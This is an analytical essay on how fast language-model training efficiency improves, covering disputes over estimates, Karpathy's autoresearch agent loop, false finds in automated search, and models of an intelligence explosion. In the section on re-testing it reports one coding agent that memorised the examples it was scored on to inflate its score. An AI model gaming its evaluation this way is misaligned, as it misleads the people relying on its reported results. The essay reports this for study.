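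It is unclear how much of this growth Ho and colleagues' estimate includes. Byrnes thinks it explains most of their eight-month halving time. A commenter on his post objects that their data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times and budgets, so the fit should find no progress if later models with the same compute were no better. But the commenter concedes that time and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues' formula also introduces error by using the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. A shared exponent would be too small for the Transformers, so the fit would attribute part of the benefit of their growing budgets to the passage of time.

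### Byrnes's argument and the replies

Byrnes's second reason for doubting the fast estimates is that he can't find enough new methods to explain them. He says changes to the core training method since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, probably improved training efficiency by less than 10×. He first estimated 3× to 5×, then raised the figure after readers pointed out methods he had missed.

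Byrnes contrasts this with Amodei's guess of about 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. He reads Amodei's description of compute multipliers as implying at least 3,000×. Some of that could come from data, or from methods that let models read longer passages, whose value Byrnes can't estimate. He suspects the rest is largely double-counting.

Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then doubles the number of chips. Data now has to travel between more machines, and the figure falls to 40%. Engineers bring it back to 60%, which looks like a 1.5× improvement. Multiplying the 2× from new chips by the 1.5× from better software gives 3×, but the company's useful compute has only doubled. Byrnes also describes engineers who adapt training to a new chip's faster, less precise arithmetic. Their work may count as a 1.3× gain in methods even though the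 chip's price-performance already includes that gain.

The charge of double counting is plausible but depends on how one reads a loose remark by Amodei. He wrote that a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year left out hardware and running efficiency, and then guessed 4× for the present. The 4× therefore probably includes both, and gains are counted twice only if someone multiplies it by growth in compute.

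Commenters also pointed out that Amodei gave 4× as the current rate, not the average since 2018. If the rate was 1.68× until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4× by 2025, the total over seven years would be about 330×, far below 3,000×. Byrnes changed his wording but doubts that progress has sped up so much, because the easiest improvements should have come first.

Another commenter collected figures for the share of peak speed that large training runs achieve. It was 30% in a 2019 NVIDIA run, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and between 38% and 55% in several runs since. This supports Byrnes on one point, because software that keeps chips busy can't have contributed a large and growing factor.

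The same commenter argued that Byrnes relied too much on the few changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The commenter listed several omissions, including refinements to mixture of experts, predicting more than one token at a time, and Muon, which the commenter estimates at 2×. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study stops in mid-2023 and did not try to cover these changes.

The commenter's main example was DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, which matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark using about a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no method in the Gopher paper that would explain the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much book text, so data could explain it. Gopher is also odd evidence for fast yearly progress, because it is older than the models it matched with less compute.

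Patel and Han's 3.7× gain from six years of recipes is well within Byrnes's limit of 10×. The speedrun's 30× gain on fixed data is three times that limit, and most of it carried over to somewhat larger models. If a third of the speedrun's gain, on a log scale, came from tuning to one small task, the rest would be just under 10×, but nobody has measured that share.

Even a generous total falls far short of the highest rates of improvement. Epoch AI notes that almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient. Multiplying Byrnes's 10× by Patel and Han's 12× for data gives 120×. The 10× annual rate can therefore hold only for the last few years, or only if it includes gains from post-training and distillation.

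### Checking the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes tested his view on the drop in training cost from roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 to $73 for nanochat, a factor of about 600. He attributed 6× to hardware, 5× to learning methods, 2.5× to software and 8× to data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so each needs its own evidence.

The hardware factor holds up. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, and each device had a peak speed of 420 trillion operations a second. Karpathy used eight H100s for three hours at about $3 an hour each. An H100's peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion operations a second, so the price of an operation fell by a factor of about 6.2. Gundlach's 11× uses NVIDIA's headline figure of 1,979 trillion, which assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the calculation.

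The other three factors must then multiply to about 95×. The software factor is uncertain, partly because the number of tokens used to train the largest GPT-2 is a guess. Karpathy puts it at about 100 billion, which would take roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 11% of what the TPUs could have done in that week at peak speed. If nanochat reached 40% of peak speed, software contributed 3.6×. If OpenAI trained on three times as many tokens, software contributed only 1.2×. Byrnes's 2.5× is within this range.

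That leaves about 38× for methods and data, compared with his 40×. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 15×, but nanochat also uses Muon and other speedrun methods that OLMo 2 lacks, and these could account for the remaining 2.5×. The breakdown is therefore reasonable, though the split between methods and data could easily be different. Over seven years, 38× works out to 1.7× a year, close to the rates at fixed scale.

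### Experiments that would decide between the views

Most of these disagreements concern runs above 10^19 FLOP, where no public experiment has varied recipe, text and budget together. Each row of the table lists one dispute, a test of it, and the results that would favour each side.

| Dispute | Experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does better text still save compute in large models? | old and new recipes on old and new text, at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP | a gain that stays near 12× supports the data explanation, and one that shrinks with each step supports its critics |
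| Have core methods gained more than 10×? | the same grid, with a recipe that adds Muon and mixture of experts | under 10× at every budget supports Byrnes, and a gain that climbs well past 10× supports the scale explanation |
| Is the LSTM's curve really so flat? | well-tuned LSTMs at 10^20 FLOP | a loss near 3.71 supports the 3,360×, and one near 3.61 cuts it to about 485× |
| Do the rates since 2023 hide compute? | post-training methods of 2023 and 2026 on the same base models, counting all compute | a gain that mostly disappears in the full count means that hidden compute produced it |
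| Does Amodei's 4× double-count? | a company retrains its model of a year ago with current methods and records operations, chip use and price separately | a fall in operations well below 4× supports Byrnes |

Patel and Han propose running their experiment at larger scale. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $3 an hour, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,100. Since OpenWebText is too small for such a run, the experiment should include a random 9-billion-token sample of the newer text as a third collection, to separate the effect of better text from that of more text. Two recipes, three collections, three model sizes and three seeds make 54 runs, which would cost about $115,000 if each uses the largest budget. That is not expensive by industry standards. Scoring every model on benchmarks and on its loss on a common set of texts would show how much of the data gain depends on the measure.

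The LSTM test takes even less compute, and its result should be easy to interpret because the two predicted losses differ by 0.1, about twenty times the variation between seeds that Narang and colleagues measured. The main difficulty is tuning, because a poor learning rate could raise the loss by 0.1 and make the LSTM's curve look flatter than it is.

Outsiders can't run the last experiment in the table because only the company has the older model's training recipe and training text. They could run the post-training test on open models, but they would have to estimate the compute used to generate any synthetic data.

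## What automated search finds and how many finds are real

In automated search, a program or an AI agent proposes changes, runs the experiments and keeps what helps. The search can log every attempt, including the failures that researchers seldom publish. These logs show what share of attempts succeed, but only for small models and for the kinds of change that agents propose.

### Karpathy's 700 experiments

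In March 2026, Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, released a small program for such a search, based on a simplified version of nanochat that runs on one GPU. The agent may change anything in the file with the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may not touch the file that prepares the data and scores the result. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training code.
2. It trains a model for exactly five minutes.
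3. It reads the model's score on unseen text, in bits per byte. This is the loss expressed as the average number of bits needed to encode each byte, so it doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and lower is better.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved, and otherwise reverts it.

Each experiment runs for the same fixed time, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The agent can therefore compare very different changes directly, but scores from different chips aren't comparable. According to VentureBeat, one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

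The best-known result came from a private version that worked on a 12-layer model for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Two days at 12 experiments an hour would allow only 576, so this version probably used shorter or parallel runs. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the training time needed to beat the largest GPT-2 on 22 benchmarks fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

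The success rate was about 3%, below even the strictest figure from Zhao and colleagues' re-test. Unlike the ideas in that re-test, though, the agent's ideas had not already survived someone else's experiment. The 20 successful changes made training 1.12× faster, an average of about 0.6% each. At that rate, a 3× yearly gain would take about 190 such changes and 6,700 experiments, if later changes helped as much as the first 20 and didn't overlap with them. In the post that Willison quotes, Karpathy estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 falls about 2.5× a year, which includes the effect of cheaper hardware. The two-day search gained about as much as six and a half weeks of that trend.

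The combined gain is almost certainly real. Karpathy ran the new version five times and got an average benchmark score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for seven runs of the old version, even though the new version trained on 8% less text. The seven old runs had a standard deviation of about 0.005, so if the new runs were equally noisy, the averages differ by about four standard errors. Single runs would have been much weaker evidence, since three of the seven old runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565 and the best scored 0.2677. The true speedup may exceed 11%, because Karpathy could have cut the training text further without losing the benchmark lead. He stopped cutting when the loss on unseen text was only just better than the old version's.

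But the total gain can be real even if some of the 20 changes don't work. If ten of them did nothing, the other ten gave about 1.2% each and the success rate was only 1.4%. A 3× gain would still take about 6,700 experiments, because that number depends only on the average gain per experiment.

### Why a low success rate produces false finds

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes, of which 50 help and 950 do nothing. The test catches 80% of the changes that help and wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones. Those rates would be respectable for a single study, but the agent keeps 40 real gains and about 48 false ones. More than half of its finds are false because it tested so many more useless changes than useful ones.

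A second test of the 88 survivors, with new runs, passes 80% of the 40 real gains and 5% of the 48 false ones, leaving 32 real and about two false. It takes less than a tenth as much compute as the first test because it covers only 88 changes.

A rule that keeps any improvement, however small, does much worse. A useless change has an even chance of scoring better than a fresh run of the baseline, so about 475 of the 950 useless changes pass, along with nearly all 50 real gains.

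| Rule for keeping a change | Real gains kept | Useless changes kept | Share of kept changes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes the 5% test once | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| passes it twice, with new runs | 32 | 2 | 93% |
| any improvement | 50 | 475 | 10% |
| any improvement, twice | 49 | 238 | 17% |

The size of the measured gain doesn't help much to separate real changes from useless ones that pass the test. If the scores follow a normal distribution and every real change has the same effect, that effect must be about 2.5 times the noise between runs for the test to detect 80% of them. The real changes that pass then show an average gain of 2.8 times the noise, compared with 2.1 for the useless ones. The useless ones passed only by luck, so their gains should average zero in new runs.

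Autoresearch keeps fewer useless changes than the third row suggests, because it compares each run with the stored score of the last version it kept, and a lucky stored score is hard to beat. If every change were useless, the first would beat the baseline with probability 1/2, the second would beat both earlier scores with probability 1/3, and so on. Over 700 changes, these probabilities add up to about six, so Autoresearch would keep about six useless changes on average. It would keep more if some changes were real gains, because a large real gain usually replaces a very lucky stored score with one that owes less to luck, which later useless changes can beat more easily.

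A second problem is that after 700 useless changes, the stored score would be about three noise units better than the code's true performance, so the loop would reject most real gains smaller than that. Running the baseline again before each comparison avoids this but lets through many more false finds, unless the agent also requires a clear margin of improvement.

About 35 of 700 useless changes would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. So the count of 20 kept changes doesn't by itself show that any of them work. The evidence for autoresearch comes from Karpathy's repeated runs with the kept changes combined.

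A false find is easy to spot when the change couldn't matter. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started about autoresearch, one commenter pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in Karpathy's chart was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. In another overnight run, the new seed didn't help, and a warm-up setting also failed to reproduce its gain. Less obvious false finds look like ordinary improvements. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) reports one in federated learning, where many sites train a shared model without pooling their data. The agent's best configuration for a breast cancer dataset did not keep its margin in runs with new seeds.

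False finds should also become more common as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied public logs of agents that improve machine learning code and found that the share of helpful changes fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on. At 43%, about 92% of the finds from the test in the example would still be real. At the 3% in Karpathy's run, only about a third would be. A rule that works well on a poorly tuned recipe can therefore fail on a mature one.

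Ji and Ding also asked AI judges to predict, before the run, whether a change would help. When the judges all agreed, their accuracy fell from 82.8% to 56.9% as improvements accumulated, but they gave verdicts just as often. Screening ideas before training could raise the success rate, but the judges were least reliable after many improvements, when a higher rate would help most. To address this, Ji and Ding have the agent propose several ideas, compare them with each other and with similar past attempts, and run only the most promising. In 4,000 training runs across three tasks, including nanochat, this gave better final results than the ordinary loop with the same number of runs.

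### A staged procedure for re-testing

Most of these problems have known remedies, and the order matters because each stage costs more per change than the one before.

1. Measure the noise floor by running the unchanged baseline with several seeds.
2. Screen every candidate with one cheap run, and keep only those that beat the baseline average by a fixed number of noise units.
3. Run the survivors again with new seeds, and judge them only on the new runs. Including the first score would bring back the luck that got them through.
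4. Combine the survivors, test the whole set against the baseline, and then remove one change at a time to see whether the result gets worse.
5. Train the remaining set on a larger model, with the larger baseline run several times too.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace control problems that follows the first three steps. It provisionally judges each change on one seed, then credits the gain only if runs with new seeds beat the baseline by at least two noise units and meet a safety requirement on every seed. It also discards any new run whose training loss is more than twice that of the original run, in case the computer was too busy to finish it properly. That check is sensible for hardware faults, but it could also hide the fact that a change sometimes makes training fail, as HybridNorm did at 3 billion parameters.

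The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gain. *SERA* (2026), which studies agents that write code, found standard deviations of 0.5 to 3 percentage points between repeated runs, with a median of 1.2. It advises scepticism about any improvement below two to three points that was measured with only three seeds, and many published gains in that field are smaller than that. Pretraining losses vary much less between runs, in relative terms, but a change worth 0.6% of the compute also moves them much less.

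The fourth step catches changes that helped when the agent added them but later became useless or harmful. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, warns against launching changes that were in good runs only "through historical accident". An agent that keeps adding parts accumulates many such changes because it tests each new part on top of all the earlier ones.

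The fifth step is necessary because some settings that suit a five-minute run are wrong for a longer one. The public autoresearch program starts with batches of about 524,000 tokens. Two later projects that ran agents on it ended up with 262,000 and 131,000, since a smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes. In nanochat, Karpathy found that a 26-layer model does better with about a million tokens, so an agent that carried its smaller batch size over to the larger model would have changed it in the wrong direction. The 20 changes from the 12-layer model did carry over to 24 layers, but that is only twice the depth, and no public test has tried them at the size of a commercial model.

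None of these steps recovers a good idea that fails the first screen, such as a method that wins only in larger runs.

Rerunning with new seeds also can't reveal that a gain comes from exploiting the test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two leading agents worked in identical loops on recordings of Quran recitation. In every run, one agent kept its solution general, even where that lowered its score, and the other memorised the examples it was scored on. The memoriser's gain would still appear with any number of new seeds, because the examples stay the same. Only data the agent has never been scored on would expose it. *Auto-FL-Research* checked two gains this way. One held up, and the other, on heart disease data, turned out to be false.

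In discussions of autoresearch, one researcher raised a milder form of this worry, asking Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation text, as the agent picks settings that happen to suit it. It is somewhat reassuring that the average score on the 22 benchmarks also rose, even though the agent tuned for loss.

### What other agents found in training code

The NanoGPT speedrun has accepted records from AI agents since late 2025. METR counted four by April 2026, each shared with a human contributor. One changed distributed training and the gating of some connections, two made individual GPU programs faster, and one raised the lowest learning rate and started training on shorter texts. METR rated none of them as a deep idea, but says that recent human records look similar and that four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.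 The agent behind the last of the four also found that compiled code had been ignoring one setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

We can't calculate a success rate from these records, because nobody published the failed attempts or the compute behind them. The most detailed public account that includes this information is Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The company let two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun that fixes the model and data. Contestants try to reach a target loss in the fewest steps by changing only the optimizer and related settings.

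The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. The agents had started from about 3,500 steps, and most of their improvement came from catching up to the human record, largely with methods that people had published.

Pruning, which meant removing one component at a time and re-tuning some settings, saved about 20 steps in Claude's final version, a third of its lead over the human record. Some components had been making the result worse. Pruning accounted for only about 5% of all runs, and Prime Intellect says the agents rarely did it on their own.

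The agents also wrongly rejected some ideas. They sometimes tried a new optimizer without adjusting its learning rate, and Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, which is when the loss usually improves most. Prime Intellect gives SOAP as an example of a promising method that the agents dropped too early in the first round, though both agents' final versions use it for some of the model's matrices. A log that counts the first attempt at SOAP as a failure would understate that idea's success rate.

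*AutoScientists* (2026) lists the seven accepted changes with which a team of agents improved the score on the public autoresearch task from 0.99476 to 0.97769 bits per byte. The first change, halving the batch size, brought more than half of the gain. Others included removing one layer and repeating Muon's matrix calculation four times instead of five. The two smallest gains were each only about 0.05% of the score. Two identical runs typically differed by about that much in the Yale students' speedrun tests, so those two gains could easily be noise unless results vary much less on the autoresearch task.

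Different agents can also settle on different recipes. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents had 20 minutes per run to train a model with under 100 million parameters, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found a combination that the other two models did not. A search that depends this much on its starting point and the order of its ideas probably ends at a local optimum, so rerunning it may be as useful as extending it.

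### Whether the finds are only tuning

The most common criticism of autoresearch is that the agent does an expensive version of what standard tuning programs already do. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter asked how it would compare with Bayesian optimisation given the same number of five-minute experiments. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past runs and uses it to choose the next settings. Kahn reports a related objection, that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of older methods for automating model design.

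Karpathy replied that the agent can change any code, not just settings that someone chose beforehand. He added that it learns from each result, so it can narrow in on a good value instead of testing a whole grid, and that it can run without human involvement. But he conceded that most of the early changes did look like tuning, and that the models seem reluctant to pursue an open-ended research direction. He blamed this half on the models' abilities and half on how people use them.

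The first part of the reply describes what an agent could do more than what agents have usually done. The accepted changes in *AutoScientists* are mostly settings. So are most of the lessons that the agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) wrote down on the same task, such as the best width, depth and batch size. That agent reached 0.9696, almost the same as Karpathy's overnight run, with a similar nine-layer model. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents improved three starting recipes by combining known techniques, but proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer. Prime Intellect ran a round in which every idea had to be new, and none of the agents' ideas beat the baseline.

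Still, agents sometimes do more than tune settings when people point them to better sources. After Karpathy told his agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, the time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Many of the changes were tuning, but some were new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers. These ideas were also borrowed, so the agent's contribution was to find, adapt and test them. Human contestants did much the same in the first months of the speedrun.

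The finds are still useful even if they are only tuning. A setting that saves 0.6% of the compute saves as much as a new architecture component with the same gain, as long as the gain holds at the model size someone uses. But a simpler program might also have found them. *Auto-FL-Research* ran ordinary scripted tuning with the same budget on four of its tasks, which is the right kind of control, but according to its discussion, comparisons with random, Bayesian and evolutionary search on more tasks are still needed. For nanochat, the obvious experiment is to give a Bayesian tuner the same 700 runs and compare the results on the 24-layer model. If the tuner also came close to 1.80 hours, the agent's ability to write code would have added little in that run.

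The files an agent may not edit limit what its search can find. Just before the agent's 20 changes, nanochat's training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly because Karpathy switched the training text to ClimbMix, a collection from NVIDIA. On a log scale, that gain is 2.7 times as large as the gain from the 20 changes together. Karpathy had tried several other collections without success, and another contributor discovered that ClimbMix worked. The agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have discovered this, because it may not edit the file that prepares the data.

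## How far automated search could speed progress under each explanation

Agents that write and run experiments let a laboratory test many more ideas. Suppose a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments a year while its largest training run stays the same size, and its training efficiency had been improving 3× a year, roughly Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models. In the simple formula for yearly progress, the log gain is proportional to the number of ideas tested, so a tenfold increase would turn 3× into 3^10, or about 59,000×. The real gain would be much smaller, because the other terms in the formula would fall as the number of ideas grew. How far they would fall depends on where progress comes from.

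Agents also need chips to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. At those shares, running ten times as many experiments of the same size would take about nine times as much total compute. Without more chips, each experiment would have to be a tenth as large.

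### If small improvements add up

If progress consists of many small gains, the additional experiments help immediately. The laboratory can also use them to repeat runs. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with ten times as many repeats the laboratory can detect gains about a third as large.

Cunningham and colleagues report, based on interviews with NanoGPT speedrun contributors, that each 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, the hundred 1% gains that compound to a 2.7× speedup in a year would cost about $250,000, which looks low at first.

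But improvements cost more to find as a set-up matures. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and quickly strips the low branches. A METR experiment on speeding up NanoGPT training fits this picture. The agent found cheap gains early, but they levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than the gains from human labour. The agent's results come from a single run, so the exact point where its gains level off is uncertain.

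Search can also stall because it improves only part of the system. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 55%, a gain of 1.8×. Even unlimited improvement to that part would give only 2×. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that stalls this way a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making models cheaper to run, and least with new architectures.

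### If breakthroughs are rare

A laboratory looking for a breakthrough needs different ideas more than repeats. The hypothetical list of Amodei's multipliers had one 10× idea in ten years, or about a 10% chance of finding one in any given year. If running ten times as many experiments meant ten times as many draws from the same pool of ideas, the laboratory would find one a year on average, but none in 37% of years and two or more in 26%.

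Agents don't yet seem to produce the kind of idea that could lead to an advance like the Transformer. None of their original ideas in Prime Intellect's trial beat the baseline, and making ten times as many adjustments to the batch size would hardly raise the chance of finding such an advance. Evidence on the quality of agents' ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings relative to human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

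Compute may be less of an obstacle. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. The Transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost less than $100 on rented H100s today. Experiments for a quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP, because those innovations only calculate the same result more efficiently. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or on no more than eight H100s.

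These figures leave out the failures, as Barnett acknowledges. If 3% of ideas succeed, as in Karpathy's run, and each failure uses as much compute as the Transformer paper did, one success takes about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs roughly $2,800. That is still cheap, but the figures also leave out much of the later work that showed the ideas held up in large models.

The cost is rising too. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew 2.5× a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. Extending the trend to 2028 gives a median of 10^24 FLOP, or about $2 million at the same rental price. Barnett thinks researchers use more compute at least partly because they have more, in which case the ideas may not require it.

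### If gains grow with compute

Small experiments are a poor guide if the best ideas work only in large runs. The hypothetical method whose gain grows as C^0.1 gives a 1.3× gain at 10^19 FLOP but none at 10^18. A laboratory that shrank its experiments from 10^19 to 10^18 FLOP to run ten times as many would see no benefit from the method.

Epoch AI gives the example of training models on human feedback or to reason step by step, which would probably have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2 but became important at GPT-4's scale. Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small runs but failed in large ones.

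Keeping the largest run fixed also limits what a good idea is worth. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

> capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the model is too small to use the better algorithms. Under the usual formula, A × T, capability would reach 100,000.

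The limit is probably softer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant, which fits its earlier comparison of fixed and growing budgets. Running ten times more experiments would then have to double the rate of progress just to restore its current pace.

### If better data drives the trend

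Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training text are the kind automated researchers could simply test. An agent can train the same small model on differently filtered text and compare the scores. Li and colleagues found that text that ranks well in small models usually ranks well in larger ones, so many of these tests could use little compute.

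However, better filters only select from text that already exists. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering to bring a one-time boost. They think laboratories could more easily expand post-training data, since AI systems could help design the tasks models practise on.

Forethought examines whether a shortage of data could stop an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. It doesn't think quantity matters much, because a laboratory can reuse the same text in every experiment, but quality is a bigger problem. So far, developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts, which brings it closer to the level of the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by spending more compute on each answer.

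Forethought is also concerned that new techniques come without explanations. Current models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote about it. An architecture that an AI system invented would have no such material, so the next model might be worse at improving it.

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion without preventing acceleration, and it would be surprised if they more than doubled the time the explosion took. The argument depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. Suppose three steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so progress would still speed up. But if the handicap multiplied by 1.5 at each step, they would take about 18, 18 and 17 months, and the acceleration would nearly vanish. Nobody has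 measured which case is closer to the truth. Forethought points out that data in many areas is already near the human level, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

### The returns to research effort

Economists measure how quickly research gets harder using the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling the effort doubles efficiency if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and multiplies it by about 1.4 if r is 0.5.

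Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. They take both to have tripled each year, so r = 1. In the thought experiment, a normal year would raise cumulative effort from 1 unit to 3. If experiments were the only kind of effort, running ten times as many would raise it to 21, and efficiency would rise 21× instead of 3×. Another year at the same pace would raise effort to 41, and efficiency would not quite double. With r = 0.5, efficiency would rise 4.6× in the first year and 1.4× in the second.

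The value of r matters even more if AI systems do all the research. Suppose doubling efficiency also doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the systems do that work 2^r times faster. The table shows how long these doublings take if the first takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
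|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips when r is above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, and slows down when r is below 1. The formula can't hold forever, since at r = 1.5 it implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months.

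Progress can also accelerate when r is low, as long as outside effort keeps growing fast enough, because more people working in parallel and sharing methods can outweigh the growing difficulty of each improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point, citing evidence that research productivity has fallen across a range of industries while research effort has risen.

### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

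Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that the usual estimates of r, which straddle 1, are wrong partly because they assume that efficiency improves 3× a year. Ho's best guess is 10×, which would raise r from 1 to about 2.1 if research effort grew at the same pace as before. Ho calls the change several-fold, but on a log scale it is only a doubling. Ho concedes that progress may have sped up only recently, in which case the 10× should be compared with the recent, faster growth in effort.

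Correcting the other error lowers r. The gains that existing models attribute to research effort came partly from scaling up a few old ideas, such as the Transformer. If half of the log gain came from larger training runs, r would fall by half, roughly cancelling the first correction. Ho doesn't know the net effect, but after examining the evidence thinks an explosion is less likely than before.

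Cunningham and colleagues tested how close current AI systems are to the threshold. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, on which multiplying effective compute by e adds about 6.5 points. Acceleration sustains itself if

> r × (proportional rise in research output per index point) × 6.5 > 1

With r = 1, research output must rise by about 15% per point. If research effort still triples each year, the same condition gives very different thresholds under Ho's corrections.

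| Yearly efficiency gain | Share of log gain from larger training runs | Returns to research | Research output needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | none | 1.0 | +15% |
| 3× | half | 0.5 | +31% |
| 10× | none | 2.1 | +7% |
| 10× | half | 1.0 | +15% |

The estimate of the actual rise comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a 4× productivity gain from Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. A 4× gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the 15% threshold but above the 7% one, so the conclusion depends on which estimate of yearly progress is right.

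The 4× is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. That would be only 2% to 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. But the effect per point seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Feedback below the threshold would still speed up research. At 9% per point and r = 1, a 1% improvement in efficiency raises research output by about 0.56%. If staff and chips kept growing as before, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback.

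In a 2026 note for METR, team members Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

OpenAI's own figures show a large increase in activity. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI statement that coding agents' share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share must have started below 1%.

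More activity doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention, and high-level planning still made up very little of what agents produced. By Anthropic's own count, the lines of code it merged per engineer rose about 8× between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company now finds that human code review limits its speed.

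Anthropic has also compared research decisions by Claude with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Good decisions matter more for finding breakthroughs than the amount of code, but this measurement also comes from the company itself.

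In August, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure environments for safety reasons. In the week after, the computing capacity for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests that they had more experiments to run than chips to run them on, and more agents would probably add to the experiments waiting for chips.

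### Whether better ideas could overcome a fixed budget

Ho sees two ways around a limit on training compute. Researchers could find ideas that scale much better than current ones even if they look poor in small tests, or they could find many ideas that help equally at every size. Ho thinks both are hard, because otherwise someone would probably have found such ideas already.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories had little incentive to make the most of small training runs because they expected their budgets to grow, so they looked for methods that suit large runs. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might change direction. Barnett likewise expects that scarce compute would lead them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. The speedrun has already produced large gains at a fixed small size, though its gains have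 since shrunk.

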